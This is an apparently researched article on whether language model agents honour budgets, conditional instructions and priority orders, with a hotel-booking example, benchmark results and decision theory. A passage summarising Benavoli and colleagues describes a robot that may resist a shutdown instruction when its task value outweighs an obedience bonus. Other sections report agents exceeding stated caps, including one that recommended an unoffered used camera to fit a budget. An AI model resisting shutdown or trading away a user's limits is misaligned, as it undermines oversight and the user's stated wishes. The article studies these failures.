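# How faithfully language model agents honor conditional and threshold constraints in user instructions

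## What users ask for when they set limits, conditions and priorities

A language model agent is software in which a large language model, a program that predicts and produces text, chooses actions and carries them out on a person's behalf. Companies use such agents to write code, answer customers and book travel. Along with a goal, users usually give the agent a budget, a condition that depends on something not yet known, or an order of priority among their wishes, and they expect it to follow all of these unsupervised. Operations research, the mathematical study of decisions, has long had a separate, exact notation for each of these forms, but agents receive them as ordinary prose.

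The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, writes that "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses nearly the same wording. The user types a request, and the model responds with a call to a tool, such as a hotel search for certain dates. The surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the conversation. The model reads them and chooses its next call, which might look up a flight or pay for a room. The loop stops when some condition is met, such as a confirmed booking. The user's budget is in the same text as the search results, and unless a developer has built a check into the payment tool, staying within that budget depends entirely on how the model reads the text.

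Structured requests are common. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected what developers ask of coding agents and sorted these requirements into 78 types. They built test instructions that combine requirements in three ways: both must hold, one must come before the other, or one takes priority when the two conflict. A typical instruction in this style tells the agent to edit only the files in one directory, reproduce the bug before fixing it, and add a test before reporting that the work is done.

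### One booking in Lisbon

Travel is easier to follow than code. Suppose a user writes:

> Book three nights in Lisbon for at most $600 in total. If my flight lands after 22:00, stay within 3 km of the airport; otherwise stay in the center. Free cancellation matters more than rating, and rating more than price. Any rating of 8.0 or above is good enough.

The flight lands at 22:40. The agent's search returns six hotels with rooms for all three nights.

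| Option | Total price | Free cancellation | Guest rating | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $540 | Yes | 8.1 | Within 3 km of the airport |
| B | $615 | Yes | 9.4 | Within 3 km of the airport |
| C | $450 | No | 9.0 | Within 3 km of the airport |
| D | $520 | Yes | 8.6 | Center |
| E | $500 | Yes | 7.8 | Within 3 km of the airport |
| F | $580 | Yes | 8.9 | Within 3 km of the airport |

"At most $600" is a hard limit, so every acceptable option must meet it. Hotel B costs $615, which rules it out, even though its 9.4 rating arguably makes it the best deal on the list and many people would pay the extra $15 if asked. The user did not offer that trade, and an agent that makes it anyway is treating the limit as a preference to weigh against quality.

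The sentence about the flight is a conditional instruction, one that applies only when a stated condition holds. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of instructions for agents, also distinguishes constraints that always apply from those that a condition activates. Since 22:40 is after 22:00, the airport rule applies as a hard limit, like the cap, and rules out D, which is in the center. An agent that books D has missed a trigger, meaning it failed to apply an instruction whose condition held. If the flight had landed at 21:40, D would have been the only correct booking, and an agent that still chose the airport would have committed a false trigger. If a tester changes only the landing time, from 22:40 to 21:40, the booking should change from A to D, and if it doesn't, the agent was not using the condition.

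A, C, E and F remain. They are the feasible options, the ones that meet every hard limit that applies.

The remaining criteria are preferences, which may go unmet if they conflict with something more important. The user has put them in a priority order, so no gain on a lower criterion makes up for a loss on a higher one. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way. Free cancellation comes first, so any feasible hotel that offers it is a better choice than C, even though C is $90 cheaper than A and has a better rating. If A, E and F sold out, C would be the right booking, because free cancellation is only a preference.

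Rating comes next, and 8.0 is good enough. Differences above that level should not affect the choice. Choosing by good-enough levels is called satisficing. A at 8.1 and F at 8.9 therefore tie. E falls short at 7.8, and its lower price does not help because rating takes priority over price. The agent should then book A because it is cheaper than F.

Hotel E costs $40 less than A, and F costs $40 more. An agent that books E gives up an adequate rating to save money. An agent that books F spends the user's money on a higher rating than the user asked for, and this error is easy to overlook because the user ends up in a nicer hotel.

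One could also read "good enough" as a minimum, so that a hotel below 8.0 is unacceptable at any price. With these six options, the agent should book A under either reading. If A and F sell out, it should book E under the good-enough reading, since E at least has free cancellation, but C under the minimum reading, which rules E out. An agent that can ask the user should probably do so then.

The wording of a request doesn't always show which parts are limits. *MAESTRO* (2026), a system for booking agents, uses a prompt that sorts users' wishes by cue words. "Must", "only" and "no later than" mark a hard requirement, "prefer", "ideally" and "if possible" mark a soft one, and ambiguous cases are treated as soft. "Stay within 3 km of the airport" contains none of these words, so the agent could record it as a preference and choose a pleasant hotel in the center instead. Treating every wish as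 hard would avoid this mistake, but in the user study for *U-Define* (2026), a planning tool built on language models, people found the tool less useful and less satisfying when it accepted only hard constraints.

All five wrong bookings could come from one habit, called collapse here, of treating limits, conditions or priorities as quantities to trade off in a single weighted score. Such a score is calculated by multiplying each criterion by a weight and adding the results. The bookings could also come from ordinary mistakes, and a booking alone doesn't show which cause was at work. An agent may book B because it valued the extra rating at more than $15 or because it lost track of the $600 limit.

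Still, there is evidence that models apply their own trade-offs when choosing from hotel lists. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among two or three New York hotels and estimated from their picks how much each would pay for one more point of guest rating. At a nightly rate of $250, the estimate was $107 a night for GPT-5.4 and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version. Across the 20 models with reliable estimates, it ranged from $68 to $1,071. Because of these differences, the average nightly price of the hotels chosen on identical tasks was $247 with one model and $393 with another.

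F costs about $13 a night more than A and is rated 0.8 points higher, which comes to roughly $17 a night per point. Each of those 20 models would lean towards F if it fell back on its own weighting of price and rating. Booking E would require a heavier weight on price than any of them had, although the most price-sensitive model came close. Kireyev found that the dollar figures shift with how the tester lays out the question, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that the error to watch for in this list is overpaying for a higher rating.

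Faithfulness here means choosing an option that the user's stated limits, conditions and priorities permit. An agent that books A is faithful even if B would have made the user happier. More than one option may qualify. Had the user said nothing about price, A and F would both be faithful choices, and the agent could use its own judgment to pick one.

### Scoring an agent that keeps some constraints and breaks others

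Benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, usually turn a request into a checklist. The checklist for the Lisbon request might have four items: a total of at most $600, a location within 3 km of the airport, free cancellation, and a rating of at least 8.0. B satisfies three of the four. Scoring by item gives B 75%, while scoring by request gives it nothing, because a request earns credit only when every item holds. Scoring by request is closer to what the user cares about, since B is still $15 over the price limit.

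The per-requirement score and the whole-request score diverge quickly as requests get longer, so an agent that reliably meets single requirements can still fail most long requests. Suppose an agent meets each requirement independently with probability *q*. It then meets all *k* requirements with probability *q* to the power *k*. At 95% per requirement, the agent meets all four requirements about 81% of the time, all ten 60% of the time and all twenty 36% of the time. At 90% per requirement, it meets all ten only 35% of the time.

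Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both scores on 14 models in *COMPLEXIF*. Their tasks are conversations in which a user adds requirements over several turns, and the model's final reply has to satisfy them all. Of these tasks, 1,245 have one to three format rules that a program can check, such as using a keyword a given number of times. Another 1,471 have about seven looser requirements each, such as keeping a persona or writing for a certain audience, and language models judge most of these. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model satisfied every requirement in at least one of eight tries, so a low score does not mean the tasks are impossible.

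The models followed every format rule in an average of 25.1% of tasks, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.4%. The average fell from 33.4% with one rule to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The share of individual rules that models followed barely changed, so a third rule adds another chance to fail without making the first two harder to follow. Better models scored higher with one rule, but most declined at the same relative rate. With three rules, 12 of the 14 models kept about a third of their one-rule score, while the two Gemini models kept about half. Forgetting does not seem to explain the failures, at least in conversations of four to ten user turns, because the models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. Letting a model reason before answering helped, raising Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%.

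Some of these failures are very small. One task asked for a poem in which the last word of each sentence becomes the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 got two of the three links right, then ended a sentence on "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so the program rejected the whole reply. That strictness is right for a budget, where $615 also misses the limit only slightly, though it may seem harsh for a poem.

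The format rules probably exaggerate the problem for bookings, since language models find it harder to control exact word positions than to compare 615 with 600. The looser requirements look more like ordinary requests. On those, the models satisfied 90.6% of single items but got everything right in only 53.0% to 76.5% of tasks, depending on the model. Those figures also depend somewhat on the judge, since changing the judge shifted a model's score by 7 points on average. The models tested are no longer the newest, and they were all writing text, with no options to choose between and no priorities to follow.

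The coding agents in *ANCHOR* had to take actions, and their two scores are much further apart. The table compares the best system's result on each test with what simple multiplication would predict from its single-item score and the average checklist length.

| Test and best system | Single items satisfied | Items per task | All satisfied, predicted | All satisfied, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
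| Xu and colleagues, format rules: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.6% | 1.7 | 44% | 48.4% |
| Xu and colleagues, looser requirements: Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.5% | 6.8 | 68% | 76.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, coding: Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.1% | 7.9 | 6% | 19.0% |

Multiplying the success rates for individual requirements underestimates the share of tasks completed without a miss in every case. Part of the gap arises because tasks differ in length, and short ones raise the average. The rest arises because misses cluster in tasks that are hard throughout, where an agent that breaks one requirement tends to break others, leaving more of the remaining tasks without a miss.

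The nearest evidence on agents that book travel comes from *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 agents used search tools to plan trips in an invented but consistent world of flights and hotels. GPT-5.6 produced a perfect plan on 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks, and the median model on 6.6%. These overall scores understate how well GPT-5.6 followed stated limits. It passed every kind of check but one on at least 86.7% of the tasks where the check applied. The exception was needs the traveler never spelled out, such as facilities for an elderly guest, where it passed 46.3%. Qi and colleagues regard the requirements as "not tradeable features", and a plan that exceeds its budget cannot count as perfect. Their separate budget score falls gradually as the overspend grows, so option B, at 2.5% over the cap, would still earn about 0.90.

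Even strict all-or-nothing scoring fits the Lisbon request badly. F passes all four items on the checklist but is the wrong hotel. C fails one item, yet it would be the right hotel if A, E and F sold out. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the second problem in their own strict score, which fails an agent for sacrificing a lower priority even when the instruction required it. Fixing that would require labeling whether each requirement still applies once a higher one has taken precedence. With six options and one correct answer, a tester can skip the checklist and check whether the agent booked A. The tester should shuffle the list first, because A is at the top and five of the 28 models that Kireyev tested chose the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time.

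## When one weighted score can stand in for limits and priorities, and when it cannot

An agent could get the Lisbon booking right by applying the user's limits and priorities in order, or by calculating a weighted score for each hotel and booking the one with the highest score. The two methods can agree on every list of hotels or only on some, depending on how finely the criteria vary and how large the weights are.

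### The exact rules

A lexicographic comparison treats each option as a list of numbers, with the most important criterion first and higher numbers better. Option *u* beats option *v* if *u* has the higher number at the first place where the lists differ. Goal programming, a planning method that sorts targets into ranked tiers, works on the same principle.

Good-enough levels require one change. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, give every criterion except the last a threshold, and compare min(value, threshold) where the plain order compares the value itself. A rating of 8.9 with a threshold of 8 counts as 8. If free cancellation is 1 or 0 and price is a negative number, the four feasible hotels become:

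- A: (1, 8, −540)
- F: (1, 8, −580)
- E: (1, 7.8, −500)
- C: (0, 8, −450)

Comparing these lists place by place again selects A.

Tercan and Prabhu distinguish thresholds from slack. "I need to get there in 30 minutes" is a threshold, while "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is slack. An agent can check a threshold by looking at a single option, but it can't apply slack until it knows what the best option is.

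An agent should handle hard limits with a filter-then-optimize rule, which discards every option that breaks a limit and then ranks the rest. The order in which the agent applies the limits doesn't matter as long as some option meets them all. If none does, the agent has to go back to the user. An agent that merely put the $600 cap at the top of a priority order would book something over $600 if every option exceeded the cap.

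### Weights that are large enough

Now try a weighted score on the airport hotels within the cap:

50 × cancellation + 30 × min(rating, 8) − 0.1 × price

The table shows these results and those for a much larger pair of weights. It also adds offer G, a room rated 8.2 that costs $30 for the whole stay and has no free cancellation.

| Option | Free cancellation | Rating | Price | Score with weights 50 and 30 | Score with weights 4,869 and 601 |
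|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 8.1 | $540 | 236 | 9,623.0 |
| F | Yes | 8.9 | $580 | 232 | 9,619.0 |
| E | Yes | 7.8 | $500 | 234 | 9,506.8 |
| G | No | 8.2 | $30 | 237 | 4,805.0 |
| C | No | 9.0 | $450 | 195 | 4,763.0 |

With the small weights, A has the highest score of the original four, so an agent using those weights would look faithful, but only by luck. If A sold out, the agent would book E, whose rating is too low, instead of F, which the user's priority order selects. And once G is available, it scores 237 points to A's 236, so the agent books G and gives up free cancellation for a lower price, although the priority order still selects A.

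The large weights work for every possible offer if ratings come in steps of 0.1 and prices run from $0 to $600. At 0.1 points per dollar, price can change the score by at most 60. The smallest difference in rating must be worth more than that, and a weight of 601 per rating point makes it worth 60.1. Cancellation must then outweigh the largest combined difference in rating and price, which is 8 rating points (4,808) plus 60 for price, or 4,868, so adding 1 gives it a weight of 4,869. Planners use the same method. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) sets a large weight on completed repair time and adds 1, so that no saving in routing cost can outweigh it.

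Smaller weights often preserve the priority order. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) describes the standard choice in scheduling, which is to weight the objectives by successive powers of some large number. Powers of 2 were enough to reproduce the priority order in the test problems solved within the time limit. But a travel agent doesn't know in advance which offers a search will return, and an offer like the $30 room would break that order if the weights were small.

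One might expect weights to fail once quantities can vary continuously, since there is then no smallest step to protect. For linear programs, problems in which all objectives and limits are linear, they don't. Sherali and Soyster (1983), in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming*, proved that some set of weights always gives exactly the same best solutions as the priority order. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) gives an explicit recipe for problems with whole-number coefficients. With *k* objectives, use the weights N to the power *k* − 1, N to the power *k* − 2, and so on down to 1, where N is at least

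3 × Δ × (the largest sum of absolute coefficients in any one objective).

Here Δ is the largest absolute determinant of any square block in the table of constraint coefficients. The proof relies on the feasible region having flat sides. From any solution that isn't the best, there is an improving direction made of whole numbers no larger than Δ. Among the objectives that change when moving along it, the highest-ranked improves by at least 1, while each lower one worsens by at most N/3. Each objective's weight is N times smaller than that of the one ranked above it, so the weighted losses total less than the weighted gain.

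This bound does not depend on where the limits are set. If a budget rises from $600 to $900, the same weights remain valid, whereas earlier methods required new ones.

The *Cardinal Optimizer (COPT) User Guide* (2022), the manual for a commercial optimization program, warns that a large weight may cause numerical instability and that the program may ignore an objective with a tiny weight. The program can avoid these problems by optimizing the objectives one after another in order of priority.

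### Priority orders that no score can represent

The weight of 601 works only because ratings come in tenths. If a website reported hundredths, a difference of 0.01 would be worth 6.01 points, and a saving of $61 would outweigh it. The weight would have to rise to 6,001, and each further decimal place would require a weight about ten times larger. If ratings could be any real number, no weight would be large enough to rank every pair of hotels correctly, and no other formula could do it either. *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function* (Debreu, 1954) is the classic source for this result.

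Suppose two criteria, *x* and *y*, can each be any real number, and *y* matters only when two options tie on *x*. No function *u* can give every pair a real number that preserves this ranking. To see why, suppose *u* exists. For each *x*, the pair (*x*, 1) ranks above (*x*, 0), so there is a gap between *u*(*x*, 0) and *u*(*x*, 1). If *z* is greater than *x*, then (*z*, 0) ranks above (*x*, 1), so the gap for *z* lies entirely above the gap for *x*. The gaps therefore never overlap, and each contains a different rational number. This would require uncountably many rationals, but there are only countably many.

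Debreu's result is compatible with Sherali and Soyster's because it concerns a score that must rank every pair of options correctly, while in a linear program only the best solution has to score highest. A booking agent is also judged by its top choice.

The proof also needs a continuous criterion with something ranked below it. In the Lisbon request, cancellation is yes or no, ratings come in tenths, and only price, which is ranked last, could vary continuously. A score for this request exists, as the table shows. Finding one is even easier for a fixed list of hotels, because numbering them from worst to best turns any consistent ranking into a score. Debreu's theorem is a weak argument against agents that use scores, because bookings and most other everyday choices don't meet its conditions.

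### Penalties for breaking a limit

A score can also imitate a hard limit by subtracting a penalty from options that break it. With the large weights above, if we subtract 9,678 from the score of any hotel that costs more than $600, every such hotel scores lower than every hotel within the limit.

The shape of the penalty matters when spending can vary continuously. Suppose an agent buys computing time under a $600 cap, and each extra dollar spent adds 1 point. If the penalty is 2 points for each dollar over the cap, the agent stops at exactly $600, because each further dollar would lose more points than it adds. If the penalty is *w* times the square of the overspend, the agent overspends by 1/(2*w*) dollars, which is 5 cents when *w* is 10. Raising *w* shrinks the overspend but never to zero, because a small enough overspend always adds more points than it loses. Hajieghrary, Walter and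 colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, prove the general version for convex problems, which include linear programs. When the limit holds back the objective in their setting, no finite weight on a squared penalty enforces the limit exactly.

Hajieghrary and colleagues study automated driving, where safety rules outrank legal rules, which outrank comfort rules. Engineers often enforce such a ranking with widely spaced weights, such as 100, 10 and 1. In nine of eleven types of driving scenario, the weights Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated were nearly equal across the three levels. One of their small examples shows why. An agent chooses amounts of two goods worth 2 points and 1 point per unit, with at most 8 units overall and at most 3 of the more valuable good. The best choice within these limits is 3 units of the more valuable good and 5 of the other.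 Any penalty above 1 point per unit on each limit produces this choice, whether or not the penalties are equal. The ranking of the limits matters only if the agent can't meet them all, so each penalty only has to exceed what the agent would gain by breaking that limit. In the driving tests, the comfort rules needed a weight of at least about 89 in some situations, but the usual spacing gave them 10.

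The simulated car solved a new planning problem ten times a second, and no single set of weights remained valid across the sampled moments of a drive. The linear result from *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* does not help here, because the driving objective is quadratic and the rules that apply keep changing. Weights would also go out of date for an agent on a long errand, as flights land, prices change and new conditions take effect. It would be safer for such an agent to enforce the limits directly than to find new weights each time.

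A penalty also differs from a filter when no option meets the limit. If every hotel costs more than $600, a filter leaves none to book, but a flat penalty lowers all their scores equally, so the agent still books one. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* includes a mathematical example in which the original problem has no solution but the version with a penalty has one, however large the penalty.

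### Infinitely large weights

Some researchers conclude that strict priorities need a different kind of number. Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, meaning that any positive amount, repeated often enough, exceeds any other. Strict priorities violate this property. If free cancellation strictly outranks price, for example, no amount of saved money can make up for losing it. A non-Archimedean utility can represent such a priority because it allows one value to be infinitely larger than another. The simplest kind is a list of numbers compared lexicographically. Another kind uses infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. Rizza uses non-Archimedean numbers to give a utility function for the lexicographic order on the plane, which Debreu's theorem rules out for real numbers. *A new cutting plane method for lexicographic multi-objective integer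 linear programming* (Cococcioni, Cudazzo and colleagues, 2024) puts infinitesimal weights on the lower-ranked objectives and optimizes a single score, so nobody has to choose how large the weights should be.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that AI systems need non-Archimedean utilities to obey an instruction to shut down. An ordinary score adds a fixed bonus for obeying to the value of the robot's task, so obedience wins only if the bonus exceeds the largest possible difference in task value. Suppose a task is worth up to 10 points and the bonus is 15. The robot shuts down when one task is at stake, but it may resist when two are, because together they are worth up to 20 points. The bonus must grow with the number of tasks, which has no fixed limit. An infinite bonus doesn't solve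 this, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8, so the robot could no longer tell a good way of doing its job from a bad one. A two-part utility that compares options by obedience first and task value second gives the right choice for any number of tasks.

The Lisbon weights have the same flaw. They are safe for one booking but can fail when the agent adds up scores across a tour of five hotels. Raising the rating from 6.3 to 8.0 at all five adds about 5,109 points, more than the 4,869 for keeping free cancellation at one of them.

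Strict priority orders run into difficulty when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues describe a robot whose top priority is "do not kill" and whose user asks it to drive out for coffee. Driving carries a small risk of killing someone, so the robot must refuse, and it must refuse almost everything else for the same reason. The problem also arises when the stakes are much lower. Suppose hotel A honors its cancellation policy with probability 99.0% and hotel B with probability 99.1%. An agent that puts the chance of a refund strictly first must choose hotel B, even if it costs $60 more and has a poor rating. Uncertainty turns a yes-or-no criterion into a continuous one, where exact ties are so rare that rating and price, which only break ties, almost never count.

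A threshold removes most of the absurdity. If the agent treats any probability above 95% as good enough, the hotels tie and the lower-priority criteria decide between them. But someone has to choose the 95%, and a hotel at 94.9% then loses to one at 95.1% regardless of price. Benavoli and colleagues reply that an instruction to shut down is clear enough for a strict priority order to be practical, provided that something safe takes over, as a qualified pilot does when the autopilot is switched off. They accept that strict orders are much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes uncertain. By that standard, a budget cap is a good candidate for strict treatment, because the agent usually knows the total before it pays, while a wish for a quiet room is a poor one.

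### How to recognize collapse

Collapse should be judged by whether the agent accepts trades that the user ruled out. The presence of a score inside the agent isn't enough, because a score with large enough weights leads to the same bookings as the priority order. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that a single score is appropriate when the objectives are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and legitimately open to trade. The Lisbon criteria are easy to measure, but they fail the last condition because the user has ruled out trading them.

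An agent that weighs its priorities against each other violates their order more often as the gain on the lower-ranked goal grows. A tester can check for this by offering hotels A and G together and lowering G's price step by step from $500 to $30. An agent that follows the priority order books A every time, while one with the small weights switches to G once G costs less than $40.

Language models vary from run to run, so in practice the switch is likely to be gradual. Benavoli and colleagues model this in people who must choose between options they find hard to compare, and who weigh the criteria slightly differently each time. To apply the model to an agent, suppose the weight on the higher-ranked criterion averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the lower-ranked criterion gets the remainder, and breaking the priority lowers the score on the higher-ranked criterion by one unit.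 If the gain on the lower-ranked criterion is two units, the agent almost never breaks the priority. At three units it does so about 11% of the time, at four 50% and at five 80%. Researchers look for a rise of this kind in experiments that vary the stakes.

Other failures can produce the same wrong booking. Zhou and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong objective, being unable to pursue the right one, and estimating the right one badly. A travel-booking agent can fail in any of these ways, and it responds differently to G's falling price depending on the cause.

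| Cause | What the agent does as G gets cheaper | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Books G more and more often | Vary the gain, with everything else the same |
| Forgetting the priority | Books G at about the same rate at every price below A's | Repeat the priority just before the choice |
| Misreading the request | Makes the same mistake across the range | Reword the request, or ask the agent to restate it |
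| Miscalculating | Errs where the arithmetic is hard, whatever the saving | Supply the totals |
| Searching too little | Books G whenever it never found A | Supply the full list |
| Ignoring the last criterion | Doesn't respond to the price | Offer A and F, which differ only in price once both ratings count as 8 |

An agent that ignores price passes the test with G perfectly and then wastes $40 on F, so a tester needs both comparisons.

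Varying the size of the violation instead, for instance by comparing hotels at $601 and $700 under the $600 cap, can't distinguish collapse from bad arithmetic. An agent that weighs the cap against other goals should break it less often when the overspend is larger, but so should one that adds up nightly rates carelessly, since a $100 error is easier to notice than a $1 error. But careless arithmetic would also make the agent reject some hotels at $599, which collapse wouldn't.

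Varying the gain has its own confounds. A huge discount draws attention to G and may make the agent more likely to forget about cancellation, so forgetting can also increase with the gain. A $30 room near an airport looks like a pricing error, and an agent that rejects it for that reason may appear stricter than it is. The agent may also read "matters more than" loosely, as many people would, and conclude that the user would make an exception to save $510. This misreading would produce the same pattern as collapse. The tester can reduce this risk by writing that free cancellation comes first whatever the difference in price.

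If the agent never books G at any of the tested prices, it may be following the priority order, or it may be using a score that weights cancellation heavily enough to rule out G at those prices. The user would get the same booking either way, at least until G is offered at a lower price than the tester tried.

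## Caps, minimums and budgets

Of the wrong bookings in Lisbon, B looks like the easiest to prevent, because a program can compare $615 with the $600 cap. The comparison only works if the total includes every charge the user will pay. Hotel F costs $580 for three nights. If the city charges a tourist tax of $8 a night at the front desk, the user pays $604, which is over the cap even though the price in the search results is $20 under it.

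### What counts toward a limit

To check a cap, an agent has to know what quantity it applies to, which charges and discounts change that quantity, whether the boundary itself is allowed, and whether the cap covers one purchase or a running total. For the Lisbon request, an exact version might be:

sum of (price + taxes + fees − discounts) over all charges for the stay ≤ $600

The words "in total" suggest that the limit includes tax, although many people who write "at most $600" are thinking of the price on the screen. A costs $564 with tax, so it is within the limit under both readings. If F were the only hotel left, the agent should ask the user which they meant.

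"At most $600" allows exactly $600, while "under $600" does not. This difference matters more for minimum ratings, because ratings come in tenths and "above 8" excludes the many hotels rated exactly 8.0, which "8.0 or above" allows. A website that rounds may also show 7.96 as 8.0. A user who wants hotels rated at least 8 on a two-stop trip probably means each hotel, so a pair rated 7.6 and 8.4 wouldn't meet the requirement, even though the average is 8.0.

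In shopping tasks, a budget may also have to account for discounts and delivery. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies every budget to the price of the goods minus coupon discounts plus delivery. In one of its examples, a basket costs 150 yuan. One coupon takes 20 yuan off orders of at least 120, another takes 10% off what is left, and delivery costs 5, so the buyer pays 122. With a cap of 120 yuan, an agent that checked the total before adding delivery would wrongly accept this basket, because the total at that point is 117.

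The total can even fall as the basket grows. Goods worth 118 yuan don't qualify for the first coupon, but adding a 2-yuan item brings the total down to 100. To check a cap, an agent therefore has to work out what the whole basket will cost at checkout, not just add up the listed prices.

### "At most", "around" and "between"

Li and colleagues at the Chinese retailer JD.com wrote 291 tasks in which an agent searches a fixed catalog and proposes a set of items that belong together, such as a phone with accessories that fit it or a meal for a group. Each task comes with five or six coupons. To make sure every task had a solution, a language model first put together a valid basket, and the rest of the task was built around the lowest price at which someone could buy it. Agents can propose a different basket, and a program recalculates the cost of whatever they propose and compares it with the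 budget.

The budget starts as a range from about 15% below that lowest price to about 15% above it, with the ends rounded outward. For a basket costing 298.14 yuan, the range is 250 to 350 yuan. The request then states the budget in one of three ways. The table uses this example and shows how often agents stayed within budget, averaged over 11 models that each ran with thinking on and off.

| Wording of the budget | Totals that pass | Tasks | Within budget |
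|---|---|---|---|
| At most 350 yuan | Up to 350 | 100 | 85% |
| Around 300 yuan | 250 to 350 | 88 | 49% |
| Between 250 and 350 yuan | 250 to 350 | 103 | 87% |

"Around" and "between" have the same passing interval, and a formula assigned the wordings regardless of the task's content, so the 38-point gap is probably due to the wording. Most misses were on the low side. With "around", 36% of all baskets cost less than the interval allows, which suggests that agents read "around 300" as "at most 300". The requests also tell agents to make the best use of their coupons, which may have pushed them further towards saving. Agents kept to a range when the request gave both ends, so they evidently misread "around" rather than being unable to handle a lower bound.

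It's debatable how much this failure matters. Li and colleagues asked 35 people how far a payment could be from a stated amount and still count as "about" that much. The median answers were 17% below and 13% above. A typical respondent would therefore consider 240 yuan too low for "around 300", but some users would surely be glad to save the money if the basket had everything they needed. The scoring is also a little lenient at the upper end, where it accepts 345 yuan, which is 15% over.

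The 15% of baskets that failed under a cap are more serious, and bad arithmetic probably explains many of them. Across all three wordings, GPT-5.5 stayed within budget on 61.9% of tasks without thinking and 86.3% with it, close to the best result, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 87.3%. Thinking helped 8 of the 11 models, but Qwen3.6-27B fell from 74.6% to 63.2%. With thinking on, it used its calculator about once per task instead of four times and made more calculation errors. If these models were mainly exceeding the budget to get better products, their results probably wouldn't depend so much on careful calculation.

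### A camera for at most $750

In ComboShoppingBench and TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, the user gives the budget at the start. In real conversations, the user may mention a limit only after the agent has recommended something. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated user who reveals facts and requirements over several turns, reacts to the model's replies and then asks for a final answer. A language model extracts the relevant evidence from that answer, and fixed rules decide whether the answer passes.

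In one scenario, the user is choosing between a Sony camera at $1,150, a Fujifilm at $899 and a Canon at $679, with a maximum of $750. A model labeled OAI-5.5, presumably GPT-5.5, first picked the Fujifilm, then switched to the Canon when the user mentioned the maximum. In another run, the user told a model labeled GDM-3.1-Pro, presumably Gemini 3.1 Pro, that a friend had praised the Fujifilm's film-like colors. The model had earlier called the Canon "a very tempting option", but it ended up recommending a used or refurbished Fujifilm.

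Nobody had offered a used Fujifilm at any price. One might well cost less than $750, and a good shop assistant could mention it after recommending the Canon, but the model made it the main recommendation without checking that one was for sale. The model seems to have traded the cap against the Fujifilm's colors by assuming a price that would fit the budget. An arithmetic error can't explain the choice, because 899 is obviously more than 750, and a model that had overlooked the cap would have had little reason to bring up used cameras. Still, one conversation is weak evidence.

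Chen and colleagues have 100 scenarios of this kind, in which the final answer must meet all the limits set in different turns. Nine models passed between 49% and 79% of them, averaging 57%. The model that failed the camera task is not one of the nine, but it passed 45% of an older set of scenarios in an earlier round.

The same nine models can usually keep track of which requirements still apply. They passed 87% to 96% of scenarios that mainly test this, such as checking a menu after one guest's lactose intolerance has cleared up and another guest, who is allergic to shellfish, has canceled. The limit scenarios may be harder because the user often leans towards an option that breaks a limit, and a model that tends to agree with users will have trouble refusing. In one, a parent with a budget of 500 yuan hears great things about a children's camp that doesn't meet the requirements and then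 asks to go ahead with it.

To test whether the conversation caused the failures, Chen and colleagues took 64 cases from the older set in which a model consistently failed, and put all the user's facts, limits and questions into a single prompt. The models passed 78% of them. They still passed 92% of the cases they had consistently passed in conversation. If a model had broken the limit to recommend a better product, it should have done the same with the single prompt, which contains the same limit and products. Most of these failures therefore look like neglect. Either the limit lost its influence as the conversation went on, or the model stuck to its earlier recommendation, which the single prompt leaves out.

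Forgetting probably doesn't explain all the failures, because requiring models to write a running summary of the user's requirements raised their average pass rate across all types of scenario only from 37.2% to 37.7%. Flaws in the benchmark may also account for some failures, since human reviewers found only 87 of 100 sampled scenarios fully valid.

### Running out of money before the carpet

An agent that remembers a budget and adds correctly still has to plan how to divide the money among several items. Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, gave an agent $1,000 to furnish an apartment with a bed frame, mattress, desk, chair, floor lamp, air purifier and carpet. It had to find three candidates for each and choose the set with the highest overall rating. The agent, which worked by clicking through web pages, picked items one at a time until it had gone over budget. It then stopped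 with some categories still empty, although cheaper candidates would have fit the budget.

If the best candidate in each of the seven categories costs $200 and the cheapest costs $120, an agent that always takes the best spends its full $1,000 on five items and can't buy the other two. Buying the cheapest item in every category costs $840, which leaves enough to upgrade exactly two. An agent can still choose one item at a time if, before each purchase, it sets aside the cheapest price for each category it has yet to reach. It then has $280 available for the first item and $200 for the second, so it can buy the best of both. That leaves $120 for each of the other five, so it buys the cheapest of each and finishes with all seven items for $1,000.

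Jiang and colleagues had a second agent write a short program instead. With three candidates in each of seven categories, there are only 2,187 possible sets, so the program can add up the price and rating of each one and keep the best set that costs no more than $1,000. But the program stores the total as a whole number, and if it drops the cents, a set costing $1,000.40 will pass.

This is a single comparison, which Jiang and colleagues chose to support their argument that websites should offer agents ready-made functions instead of pages to click through. But it shows that an agent can take a budget into account and still fail by checking it too late, which is a different type of failure from trading, bad arithmetic or neglect.

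### When every payment is allowed and the total is not

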